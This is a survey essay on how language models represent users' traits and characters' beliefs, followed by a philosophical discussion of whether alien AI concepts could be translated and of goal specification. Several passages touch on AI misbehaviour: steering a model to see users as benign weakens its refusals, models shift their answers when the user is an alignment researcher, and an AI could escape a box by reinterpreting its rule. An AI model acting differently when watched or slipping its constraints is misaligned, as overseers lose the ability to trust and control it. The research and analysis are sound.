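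The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the model's, and is zero when they are identical. If the model gave "benign" 0.8 and "adversarial" 0.2, and the student gave 0.5 to each, the divergence would be 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The student receives no information about the conversation except the user vector, so training forces the model's predictions about the user into that vector's 128 numbers.

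Holmov and colleagues applied this to three small models, using about 58,000 conversations. About 27,000 were real exchanges with chatbots, and the rest were adversarial prompts, included because hostile users are rare in ordinary chats. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the user vector recovered the model's guesses with 77 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for probes trained on the full activation, so the compression lost little.

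To change the model's guess about a user, they used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a network's activations to see how its behaviour changes. For example, to change the guessed gender, they averaged the user vectors for users the model had guessed were male, did the same for those it had guessed were female, and added the difference between the two averages. They then counted how often the model's answer about the user changed. For comparison, they also steered with a difference calculated from the full activations, and with a random vector.

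| Model | User vector | Full activation | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector had an advantage here because training had fitted *B* to influence answers to these same questions. But steering also changed some open-ended output, such as which film the model recommended. Making the model represent a user as well-meaning also made it refuse harmful requests less often.

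The edits were not very precise. When Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, its answers about the other twelve changed 37 percent of the time on average. Some of these changes could be reasonable, because a high income is evidence about someone's education. Other overlaps are harder to justify. The direction from adversarial to benign users was almost the same as the directions from people who distrust AI to people who trust it and from hostile to conversational users. The average cosine similarity among four such directions was 0.91. These models barely distinguish users who doubt a chatbot's answers from users who want to misuse it, though a person normally would.

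A model may also represent a fact about a user differently when it is told the fact than when it infers it. The researchers trained probes on prompts with openings such as "Hi! I don't have much money." For Llama-3.1-8B, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, using a measure that combines precision and recall. On natural conversations they scored 0.43, where guessing would give about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on that kind of conversation and 0.72 on the explicit prompts. Earlier studies that introduced users through explicit statements may therefore have missed much of what models infer in ordinary use.

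The models represented users in somewhat similar ways. Holmov and colleagues took conversations on which two models guessed differently about the user, and rotated one model's user vectors to fit the other's space. The second model's probes then recovered the first model's guess 53 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent after a random rotation.

Holmov and colleagues use "belief" to mean a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the user, and they did not check whether those answers were true. When they worded questions about the same attribute differently, about a quarter of the answers, on average, differed from the most common one. They also chose the attributes themselves, so the user vector may not contain everything the model infers about someone. Most of the attributes are traits, and a system can sort users by income or mood without representing what they believe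 about the world.

Larger commercial models can also respond to who a particular user is. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code normally includes the user's email address in what the model reads. A quarter of the identities were well-known people in AI. The others were invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the general public. The tasks were unrelated to the user. In one, Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to really act that way.

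The model's stated confidence averaged 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known people in AI than with the general public. It was 5 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, which is nearly eight standard deviations below the general-public average. Zhong and colleagues then tested her identity on 24 models from six families. Stated confidence was lower than with ordinary users in 22 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. When they repeated the full experiment on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Yudkowsky's identity produced the largest overall change and Askell's ranked 45th.

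These effects are small, and Zhong and colleagues don't know what causes them. A model might predict that an alignment researcher will examine its answers more critically, or it might associate certain names with texts that express more doubt. The models' written reasoning rarely helps decide between these explanations. In the main experiment with Claude, the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1 percent of trials.

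### How a model keeps track of what a character knows

The most detailed evidence on how models represent beliefs comes from *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), which traces how Llama-3-70B answers questions about very short stories. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The right answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if it is what she believes the bottle contains.

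The model relies on attention, which lets a network processing one token retrieve information stored at earlier tokens. Prakash and colleagues found that the model labels things by their order of appearance. It labels Bob and Carla as the first and second characters, the bottle and the cup as the first and second objects, and beer and coffee as the first and second drinks. It then uses these labels in what the researchers call lookbacks.

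In the binding lookback, the model connects a character, an object and a drink. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels "second character" and "second object" with coffee's own label, "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their labels reach the final token. Attention then finds where in the story the model stored the same two labels, and retrieves "second drink".

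At this point the model has the label "second drink" but not the word it needs to write. In the answer lookback, it uses the label to find the matching place in the story and retrieves "coffee".

The model uses the visibility lookback when a story includes a sentence stating that Carla can observe Bob. It creates another label at that sentence and copies it to the tokens that follow. While processing the question, it uses this label to look back at the sentence and retrieve information about Bob. Its answer about what Carla thinks is in the bottle then changes from "unknown" to "beer". Prakash and colleagues are less certain about this part. The model seems to retrieve Bob's order label, but stories with only two characters can't confirm this.

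The researchers tested the account by copying activations between stories. Suppose the original story's answer is coffee, the second drink. In the other story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is tea, the first drink. They ran the model on both stories and copied the final token's activation from the other story into the original. If that activation held the word, the model should now answer "tea". If it held only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

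Copying produced both results, "beer" at layers 34 to 52 and "tea" after layer 56. The "beer" answer is strong evidence that the model was following a label, because it is hard to explain otherwise. To test the binding lookback, Prakash and colleagues reversed the order of the two sentences in the story and exchanged the activations at the drink words. This made the model give the other drink, most clearly at layers 33 to 38.

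To test how the model tracks visibility, the researchers copied activations from a story in which one character could see the other into one in which she couldn't. Copying at the sentence about visibility changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink only at layers 10 to 23. Copying at the question changed it only after layer 31. Copying at both places worked at every layer from 10 onwards, including the layers where neither worked alone. This would be expected if the model was matching a label at the question with a label at the sentence.

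Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly, so the results don't show how often it succeeds, only how. The researchers found similar mechanisms in two other models and on another set of stories. But much of what these mechanisms do is keep track of details, which would help with any story about who put what where. When Carla fills the cup herself, for example, one can infer her belief about it from what she did. Only the visibility lookback deals specifically with what someone is in a position to know.

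The characters in these stories also either know what a container holds or have no idea. False beliefs are harder, because the model must keep a character's view separate from the facts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained probes on two models with about seven billion weights each. The probes could read the main character's belief and the facts separately. Steering along the directions the probes found changed the models' answers, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. Bortoletto and colleagues later found that the representation of the facts was fairly stable, while the representation of the character's belief shifted with prompt changes that should have made no difference.

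### Why false-belief tests are hard to interpret

The standard test of theory of mind comes from developmental psychology. In the original version, from 1983, a boy called Maxi knows that there is chocolate in the blue cupboard. While he is out, his mother moves it to the green one. Children were asked where Maxi would look for it when he came back. The right answer is the blue cupboard. None of the three-year-olds gave it, but 57 percent of those aged four to six did, and 86 percent of those aged six to nine.

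Language models began to pass such tests several years ago. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation by Michal Kosinski, in which a research assistant wrote 40 new tasks so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to a task could make the earlier GPT-3.5 fail. In one task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model correctly predicted that they would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model still made the same prediction.

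Perhaps, then, the models had learned how stories of this type usually go. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) examined how much of people's performance the statistics of language could explain in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They tested 41 models whose weights anyone can download on 192 short passages. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. The first character sees the move in half the passages and is absent in the other half. The order in which the passages mention the two locations also varies, so a model can't succeed just by naming the last one.

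Only 14 of the models were reliably sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. The best model scored 74.5 percent and the average was 56.4 percent, compared with about 82.7 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose by roughly 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights.

Trott and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities could fully account for people's answers. For all 41 models, knowing whether the character had seen the move still helped predict those answers after the model's probabilities were taken into account. So these models had learned from text only part of what people use in this task. Some of the gap may be due to the limits of smaller networks rather than of text, since larger models did better and the sample left out the strongest commercial models.

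Some of the models' success also came from the verb "thinks". Half the passages end with a phrase like "John thinks the book is in the", and the others with one like "John looks for the book in the". Both people and models were more likely to name the old location after "thinks", probably because speakers often use "thinks" for doubtful or wrong beliefs and "knows" otherwise. The effect was about as large in people as in the typical model, so the statistics of language would be enough to explain this effect in people.

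This habit helps when the character has a false belief and hurts when the belief is true. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found this pattern when they gave the same passages to 17 open-weight models. Larger models were much better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, so testing only false beliefs would have missed the decline. In the one model they followed through training, the pattern appeared while the model was still learning only to predict text. They also found a direction in the activations corresponding to "think", and steering with it changed the answers. Kouwenhoven and colleagues don't conclude that the models never reason about beliefs. A habit can interfere with reasoning without replacing it, and adults also find the true-belief passages slightly harder.

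### How current models do on harder tests

Newer models need to be tested with harder questions, but a question can look harder than it is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about beliefs inside other beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. Suppose Amy and Ben both see someone put the cake in the fridge. Ben leaves, and Amy then sees it moved to the cupboard. Amy now thinks the cake is in the cupboard, but she thinks Ben believes it is in the fridge, because that is where he last saw it. If Ben had stayed and they had watched the move together, she would think he also believed it was in the cupboard, and anyone who knew where the cake was could give the right answer.

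You and colleagues therefore count how many different events are needed to determine the layers of belief in a question. In Hi-ToM, an existing benchmark, only 2.5 percent of the questions with four layers of belief needed four different events. They wrote 1,000 new questions in which each layer depends on its own event, and asked four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to answer them without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy fell from 73.5 percent with one layer to 20.0 percent with four. GPT-6 Sol did best, but its accuracy fell from 92.0 to 32.5 percent.

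People did even worse than the models, so these scores don't show that the models lack theory of mind. In a small pilot study, participants got 6.7 percent of the four-layer questions right, though they couldn't reread the story while answering. The models' errors are more informative than their scores. The models often gave the answer to a question with fewer layers, so they may have failed to track whose view the question was about.

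Another experiment separated reading a story from reasoning about it. A model listed who had witnessed each event and who knew that they had, and an ordinary program worked out the answer from the list. On the written stories, this raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 42 percent with step-by-step reasoning to 76 percent on four layers, and from 44 to 90 percent on five. So the model could usually extract the facts about who knew what, but often went wrong when it had to combine them.

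All these tests involve answering questions. A system that plans around people also has to use what it represents about their beliefs when it acts. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. A model may correctly predict what someone will do and then fail to act on the prediction, possibly because it uses what it represents about beliefs only when the situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem.

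*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models create beliefs in simulated characters. The models could move people and objects between rooms but could not persuade the characters by talking. For example, to make a character named Liam falsely believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model can let him see it there, send him out, and then move it. Some tasks involved what one character believed about another's beliefs, and some combined up to three goals.

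GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants, who were probably better than average because they had passed two screening tasks. Its results varied more than theirs when the setting of a task changed, for example from a hospital to a wedding. Most of the other recent models did much worse at creating false beliefs than at answering questions about them, but GPT-5 showed no clear difference. Language models therefore do not always have a gap between literal and functional theory of mind, at least in a simple world where characters only watch. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and later models may do better.

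### Whether predicting choices amounts to understanding a mind

Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, predicts people's choices well, but Orr and colleagues object that it leaves out cognition. The effect of the word "thinks" shows how a system can predict people's answers without understanding beliefs. A system that had learned nothing about beliefs except that "thinks" often introduces a mistake would reproduce some of people's correct answers in the false-belief test, along with some of their errors. On those passages it would look like a model of human thought. To tell the difference, researchers have to change the situation so that the association with "thinks" and the character's knowledge lead to different answers. Centaur also predicted choices well when a task had a new cover story, but that is weaker evidence of understanding than such a test could give,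 because the structure of the choice stayed the same.

*Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) gives the example of a robot that helps an elderly man with his daily medication. One day he doesn't mention it and seems hesitant. A system that only fits behaviour might classify him as someone who tends to miss doses. A system that represents beliefs would consider whether he thinks he has already taken the medicine, has forgotten, or is avoiding the subject. All three might lead to the same prediction, that he won't take it. But if the robot shows him that today's pills are still in the box, he will probably take them if he thought he already had, and probably won't if he is avoiding them. The paper is a proposal without experiments, but its example shows how representing beliefs lets a system predict what happens when someone learns something new.

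By that standard, present systems have passed the first of the four grades, fitting behaviour, and partly reached the second, representing beliefs and aims. The lookback experiments show a model using a representation of who can see what, and GPT-5 could arrange events so that characters formed particular beliefs. These representations are still unreliable when beliefs are nested or the wording is misleading. There is less evidence about aims, because the lookback stories involve none and Holmov and colleagues' measure of intent has only two values.

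There is no good evidence yet that these systems simulate people's thinking in detail. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that writing as a character resembles simulation, because the model adopts a perspective and writes what someone in that position would say. But the one mechanism that researchers have traced closely looks up labels and does not simulate Carla's thoughts. The experiments also do not show a system using a general account of how human cognition works, and nobody has extracted one from Centaur's weights.

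## Whether alien concepts could be translated at all

An AI can represent people's beliefs fairly well and still categorize the world differently from them. An alien concept is one an AI uses that has no human equivalent, either as a single word or as a combination of words. Philosophers of language debated a version of this translation problem long before language models existed. They asked whether someone who encounters an unknown language could ever be sure of translating it correctly, and whether a language could exist that nobody could translate into ours.

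### Quine's field linguist

In 1960, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist trying to learn a language that no outsider had studied, without an interpreter. He called this radical translation. A rabbit runs past, and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit" or "Look, a rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations and noting whether the speaker agrees. The linguist also has to guess which of the speaker's answers, "Evet" or "Yok", means yes, and can do this by repeating the speaker's own statements back and seeing which answer usually follows. If the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" in just the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?", the linguist has good evidence about what the sentence means.

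It is harder to tell what the word refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. "Gavagai" could refer to any of these, and the speaker would agree to it on the same occasions whichever it meant. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. If the linguist points to the ear and then to the foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai, the question relies on a local word that the linguist has translated as "same". If that word means "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker would say yes even if a gavagai is a rabbit part. The linguist could therefore change both translations together and get a different dictionary that fits the same answers.

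Quine thought that this held for whole languages. Two translation manuals could fit everything that speakers say, or would say in any circumstances, and still give incompatible translations of many sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine concluded there is no fact of the matter about which translation is correct, not merely that the linguist lacks the information to tell.

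Quine made exceptions for sentences closely tied to what people can see, which are fairly safe to translate, and for some logical words, such as "not", which turns a sentence that speakers accept into one they reject. Theoretical sentences such as "Neutrinos lack mass" are the least safe. Quine also accepted that people can group things differently. Some islanders reportedly call pelicans their half-brothers, and have a short sentence that they would agree to on seeing either a pelican or a half-brother. English has no word for this group, but "half-brother or pelican" describes it, so it isn't an alien concept.

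Demichelis (2026), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that machines face the linguist's problem too, and that people can hope for only partial interpretations of complex algorithms. But AI researchers have much more evidence than the linguist. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that they can know nearly all the computational facts about a system, including its weights and activations, and what it would do under different conditions.

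According to Chalmers, on most theories, what a state represents depends on the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. Information alone can't show whether a network represents rabbits or rabbit parts, because the two always appear together. Use might distinguish them. Researchers could check, for example, whether one rabbit adds one or several to the network's total. Quine would probably reply that they had already made a choice in deciding which state was the total. He made a similar reply about bilingual speakers, whose brains, he thought, could reveal only the speakers' private translation manuals. The additional evidence therefore narrows the options but doesn't refute him.

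If two translations of an AI's concepts fit all possible evidence, choosing the wrong one would be fairly harmless in practice, because both would correctly predict what the AI does in every situation. Translations that agree only on the cases tested so far are dangerous, because they may differ on new ones. Sorting fruit by taste and by colour, for example, gave similar results until someone added a banana.

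### Davidson's case against untranslatable schemes

Donald Davidson developed Quine's approach into a general method for interpreting speakers. Suppose you see a ketch sail past, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. Your companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if they have good eyesight and a clear view, they more likely use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. To work out what people mean, we need to know something about what they believe, but we usually learn what they believe from what they say.

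Davidson's solution is to assume from the start that a speaker is right about most things. The interpreter matches each sentence the speaker accepts with conditions that hold when they accept it, and attributes only errors that can be explained. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thinks we have no choice about it, because nothing can count as a mistake until we have established general agreement.

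Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) argues against the idea that other minds might have concepts wholly unlike ours.

1. Languages share a conceptual scheme if people can translate them into one another.
2. A wholly alien scheme would therefore be a language that we couldn't translate at all.
3. We would need some other reason to call it a language. The usual suggestions are that it organises the world or our experience, or that it fits the evidence.
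4. People can organise only what already consists of separate things, as someone tidying a closet arranges the shoes and shirts. A language that organised the world would therefore distinguish many of the same things as ours, and we could start translating it.
5. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would therefore have to be largely true but untranslatable.
6. We have no understanding of truth in another language that is independent of translation.

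The last step relies on work by the logician Alfred Tarski. On his account, a theory of truth for German must imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence.

This is also the easiest step to doubt. Suppose one machine printed symbols that nobody could read, and another machine scanned them and kept finding shipwrecks. We would have good reason to think that the symbols contained true information about where the wrecks were. Davidson could reply that we had begun to translate the symbols, since we could match them with locations. That reply seems fair, but it also shows that someone can know there is something to translate while still being far from a full translation.

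One might try to reach an alien language in stages. Perhaps people could translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, even though nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated their statement correctly. The same doubt would arise if people relied on a familiar AI to explain a much more advanced one.

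Davidson allows that one language can have a simple predicate that nothing in another language matches. We can make sense of such a gap because the languages have enough else in common. His argument therefore allows an AI to have some alien concepts, and counts only against the possibility that all of its concepts are alien.

It also assumes that concepts are tied to a language, whereas a neural network might group things in a way that never shows in its words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might find a pattern of activations, measure when it occurs and change the model's behaviour by altering it, yet be unable to say what it represents. That would be some evidence of an alien concept, though the researchers might not have thought of the right description yet.

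Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect that some ways of grouping a network's internal states can't be described. All finite descriptions fit in a single infinite list, but if the states can vary continuously, no such list could include every possible grouping. They accept that this doesn't show that trained models use any of the groupings that lack a description. Real computers also have a finite number of states, so every grouping has a description, even if it is far too long for anyone to understand.

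### Could an AI's states have alien meanings?

Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could have alien contents, meaning that their outputs could express things that no human language can. In one of their examples, average lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI data on medical records, weather, crime, social media activity and traffic. It finds a crucial factor, and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as examples. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which people could name. But it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would struggle even to say what sort of thing it was.

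Another example is an AI that makes maps and can redesign its own methods. It chooses projections that people find unnatural, combines spatial, temporal and political relations, and makes the meaning of each symbol depend on the others. Eventually nobody can read the maps, or even recognise them as maps. The lifespan case is less extreme because people at least know that the AI is sorting things by whether they have the factor.

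Even an AI that writes English might not mean what the words normally mean. If it prints "Lucie is high risk", we still need a reason to think its output means that Lucie is high risk. Metasemantics is the study of what gives words and states their meanings. For example, "Aristotle" may refer to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. Many theories appeal to speakers' intentions or to the conventions of a community, and an AI might have neither. Cappelen and Dever suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used in its training, extracts and stores text.

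This seems to allow almost anything to have a meaning. Someone could claim that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because in rocks an arrangement of quartz crystals creates meaning. To rule out such cases, Cappelen and Dever consider what we use meanings for, such as explaining actions and judging whether they are rational. They imagine an AI that guides the world economy, whose outputs represent probabilities over strategies in certain games. We might accept these as meanings if they helped us judge how well the AI was doing its job. The rock's supposed meanings don't help us in any comparable way. However, Cappelen and Dever admit that some systems might have too little in common with us for this approach to work.

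Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why the methods of Quine and Davidson might not work on an AI. One is that we could recognise that the AI was classifying things intelligently but have no categories that matched its own. The lifespan example makes this plausible, but Davidson had already conceded the point. The AI and the researchers are dealing with the same patients, birds and weather, so the researchers can say exactly where translation fails.

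The map-making AI would be a counterexample to Davidson, because its maps are supposed to be wholly incomprehensible. But the obvious evidence that they are maps would be that a robot could use them to find its way around. Even if researchers could never translate a map symbol by symbol, they could change part of it, see where the robot went wrong, and so learn something about what that part represented.

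Gaps of this limited kind, if they are possible, seem likelier in some subjects than in others. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that an advanced AI's concepts of dogs or tables probably won't become more alien as it improves, since there may be no better way to tell what people would call a dog than to use the features people use. Theoretical concepts are more likely to become alien, because even humans keep replacing them. Our physics has changed greatly since the ancient Greeks, while our concept of a dog has not. The essay also expects an AI to invent specialised concepts for its own activities, just as people had no use for the concept of a pawn before they invented chess. These claims roughly agree with Quine's view that translation is most reliable for sentences close to observation and least reliable for theoretical ones.

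Cappelen and Dever think the more important reason is that radical translation needs a subject that has beliefs and desires, acts rationally, or knows things. They thought the AI systems of the time had only something analogous to beliefs and nothing like desires.

That now looks doubtful for systems that act. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) rejects several objections to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, including the objection that a system trained only on text can't understand the world outside it. But it leaves open whether they have the sort of beliefs and desires involved in complex plans. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on a wide range of theories, language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) can have beliefs and desires. The main exception is the view that beliefs require an internal organisation like that of humans.

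Cappelen and Dever have changed their view considerably. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their more recent "Whole Hog Thesis", according to which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that knows, believes and desires things. Davidson's method relies only on behaviour, so one can use it without accepting this thesis. For example, when GPT-5 sends a character out of the room so that he won't see a coffee machine move, attributing aims and beliefs to GPT-5 helps to explain what it does.

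The objection still applies to a program that only searches for patterns in data, like the one in the lifespan example. Cappelen and Dever suggest interpreting such a tool through its relation to its makers and what they want from it. Here, that at least identifies the topic of whatever the program has found, since the finding is supposed to explain why people are dying younger.

### Finding a near match or learning the concept

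Cappelen and Dever suggest two other ways to deal with a concept that has no translation. One is bridging, or finding a human content that corresponds to it closely enough. People already do this with each other. Two people who think of Aristotle in different ways can still talk about him, and a description of a painting conveys part of what the painting shows.

A bridge can also connect contents of different kinds. "Ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so it doesn't strictly mean "I am in pain", but someone who treats it as that statement will understand most of what is going on. With an AI, the interpreter would look for a human concept that plays a similar role. If an AI had no concept of harm, for instance, people who wanted it to avoid harming anyone could look for one of its concepts that depended on facts about human flourishing.

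How close a translation must be depends on its purpose. Suppose that the factor behind the falling lifespans affects 1,000 people, and the nearest human description is "over sixty and living near the canal". If this covers 900 of those people and 100 others, it may be good enough for deciding where to send doctors, but it would be a poor guide for someone looking for the cause, who most needs to understand the 200 people it gets wrong. An AI told to avoid harm might cause similar trouble if its nearest concept to harm differed from ours mainly in unusual situations and it could create those situations. Some mathematical results give conditions that guarantee a translation, but a translation can seem to work without that guarantee.

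The other remedy is integration, which means learning the alien concept and adding it to our language. Suppose an AI flashes a red light whenever it detects a certain property, and people introduce the word "gloobish" for that property. They could define the word in two ways.

With semantic deference, "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes", so the reference to the AI is part of the meaning. Such a definition is easy to set up but adds little understanding. Similarly, someone who knows no Greek could stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, and still have no idea what it means.

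Under metasemantic deference, "gloobish" means the property itself. People's reliance on the AI explains how the word got its meaning but isn't part of that meaning. If engineers later rewired the light to flash at ducks, ducks would become gloobish under semantic deference. Under metasemantic deference, the word would still mean the original property, and people could say that the light was now wrong.

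Cappelen and Dever want metasemantic deference but aren't sure people can achieve it with an AI. When people defer to experts, they usually assume the experts know more than they do, and an AI may not know anything in the sense that experts do. The way people defer to each other might also be the wrong way to acquire a meaning from a system whose meanings arise differently from ours.

Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms because other people can tell the difference. If only the AI could recognise gloobish things, people could use the word correctly but couldn't check what the AI told them. To do that, they would have to learn to apply the word themselves, perhaps from examples, as researchers have managed with a few machine concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues for coining new words for such concepts, and Chalmers thinks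 some may need new notation.

Nobody knows how often this would work. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines "Explanatory Optimism" as the conjecture that general AI systems built from neural networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and beyond human understanding. Much research on interpreting AI models depends on something like this being true.

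### When the world turns out to have another dimension

Translating concepts correctly may not be enough if the world turns out to have features that the concepts don't cover. Kaj Sotala raised this problem in his *Concept Safety* series, using Gärdenfors's idea that concepts are regions in a space of qualities. Creatures who think they live on a flat surface might draw a rectangle and forbid anyone to enter it. If they then discovered height, they would have to decide whether the forbidden area extends upward forever or whether someone can climb in from above. Their rule specifies only a length and a width, and infinitely many three-dimensional shapes have that rectangle as their base, so the rule doesn't determine which shape is forbidden.

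Similarly, before people invented aircraft, landowners had rights over an area marked on a map, and nobody had needed to decide how far up those rights went. Courts and legislators eventually limited them to a certain height. Sotala worried that an AI told to stay inside a box might learn quantum mechanics, in which location is no longer a basic concept, and find a way to leave without breaking the rule as it now understood it. More generally, an AI that discovers a new dimension might find something that meets all the old criteria but differs along that dimension in a way people would hate.

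Quine's worry also has a more practical form. Before aircraft, there may have been no fact about whether "my land" included the air a mile above it, so an AI could have translated the phrase perfectly and still not known whether to treat that air as the owner's.

Sotala suggests that people handle such cases by treating concepts as tools for getting what they value. He bases this on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The value of a situation includes the rewards it can lead to later. If situation A gives no reward but leads to situation B, which gives a reward of 5, A has a value of about 5. A system can therefore benefit from grouping situations by what they lead to. A program that DeepMind trained to play *Space Invaders* represented some game positions as similar even though they looked different, because they had similar values.

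On this view, when a new dimension appears, people redraw the concept to best serve what they already cared about. A plane flying high enough does the landowner no harm, but needing permission from everyone along the route would make flying nearly impossible. Physicists who learn that location isn't fundamental still don't jump out of high windows, because the new theory doesn't change how much the fall would hurt. Sotala hopes that an AI could go on valuing things as its old model described them, and use those values to decide how its old concepts apply in the new model.

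This is a good account of how people handled aircraft, but it assumes the values are clear even when the concept isn't. A commenter on the post pointed out that the difficulty then becomes giving the AI initial values that are defined using its poor early model of the world but still work once it is far more intelligent. Sotala agreed that this was a key problem and had no worked-out way to define the initial values.

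Values can have undefined boundaries too. "Harm to the landowner" seems clear enough for a plane flying at 10,000 metres, but less clear for a camera drone at 50 metres. People also disagree about which values should decide the matter. Sotala supposes that some landowners cared more about controlling everything above their land than about other people's convenience. Whoever trained the AI would have to choose whose values it used.

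### Options that people could not have imagined

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans in every respect, would probably have options that humans could never have thought of and that human concepts describe poorly. Nobody can give a direct example, since a human would have to think of it. Conitzer therefore imagines humans who are somehow committed to doing what ants want, as ants understand it, and writes short memoirs from these humans' point of view.

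In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never develop science, so they can't help when a disease kills the colonies. In another memoir, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the colonies in order to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this or understood it afterwards.

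Restricting the humans doesn't solve the problem. If they can only give the ants information, they can explain where food is but not what an infection is. If they can take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug. In another version, the humans may do anything except alter the anthills, and they fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect one species on one planet. In the last, a council studies what the ants *would* want if they understood as much as humans do, and decides that the ants would want to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature.

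The comparison with ants may exaggerate the gap. Ants can't combine concepts to describe something new, as an English speaker can with "half-brother or pelican", and they can't spend years learning a theory. Conitzer considers whether humans could eventually understand anything important with enough time and help, but sees no reason to be confident that they could. He points out that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But physicists use the theory to make very accurate predictions and build things that work, which suggests that humans can use a concept well without finding it intuitive.

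Conitzer also accepts that the argument doesn't cover every dangerous AI. A system might be far better than humans at only some things, or imitate people well without understanding much, and still be a serious threat. Alignment methods that seem hopeless for the humans in the memoirs could be useful for such a system.

Even if an AI could explain an option to us perfectly, our existing wishes might not determine whether we wanted it, just as the rule about the rectangle didn't determine the height of the walls. This is the hardest part of the argument to answer, and it doesn't depend on humans being as limited as ants. Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well may be "philosophy-complete", meaning it would require solving every other problem in philosophy, including whether there are objective facts about right and wrong. He borrows the term from computer science, where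 people often find workable approximate methods for problems they don't expect to solve efficiently in general, and he thinks people might do the same here.

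## When translation between two sets of concepts is guaranteed

An engineer who states an AI's goal in one set of concepts needs to know whether the goal will keep its meaning when the AI adopts another set. A few researchers have looked for mathematical conditions under which a translation between the two sets must exist. Their results apply both to an AI that revises its own concepts and to two minds with different concepts, such as a person and an AI.

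### An AI told to make diamond

The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know chemistry but nothing about what is inside an atom. They give the AI a model of the world in which atoms are the smallest things, each with a number for its element. The AI's goal is then to maximize the number of carbon atoms, numbered 6, that have four neighbours also numbered 6.

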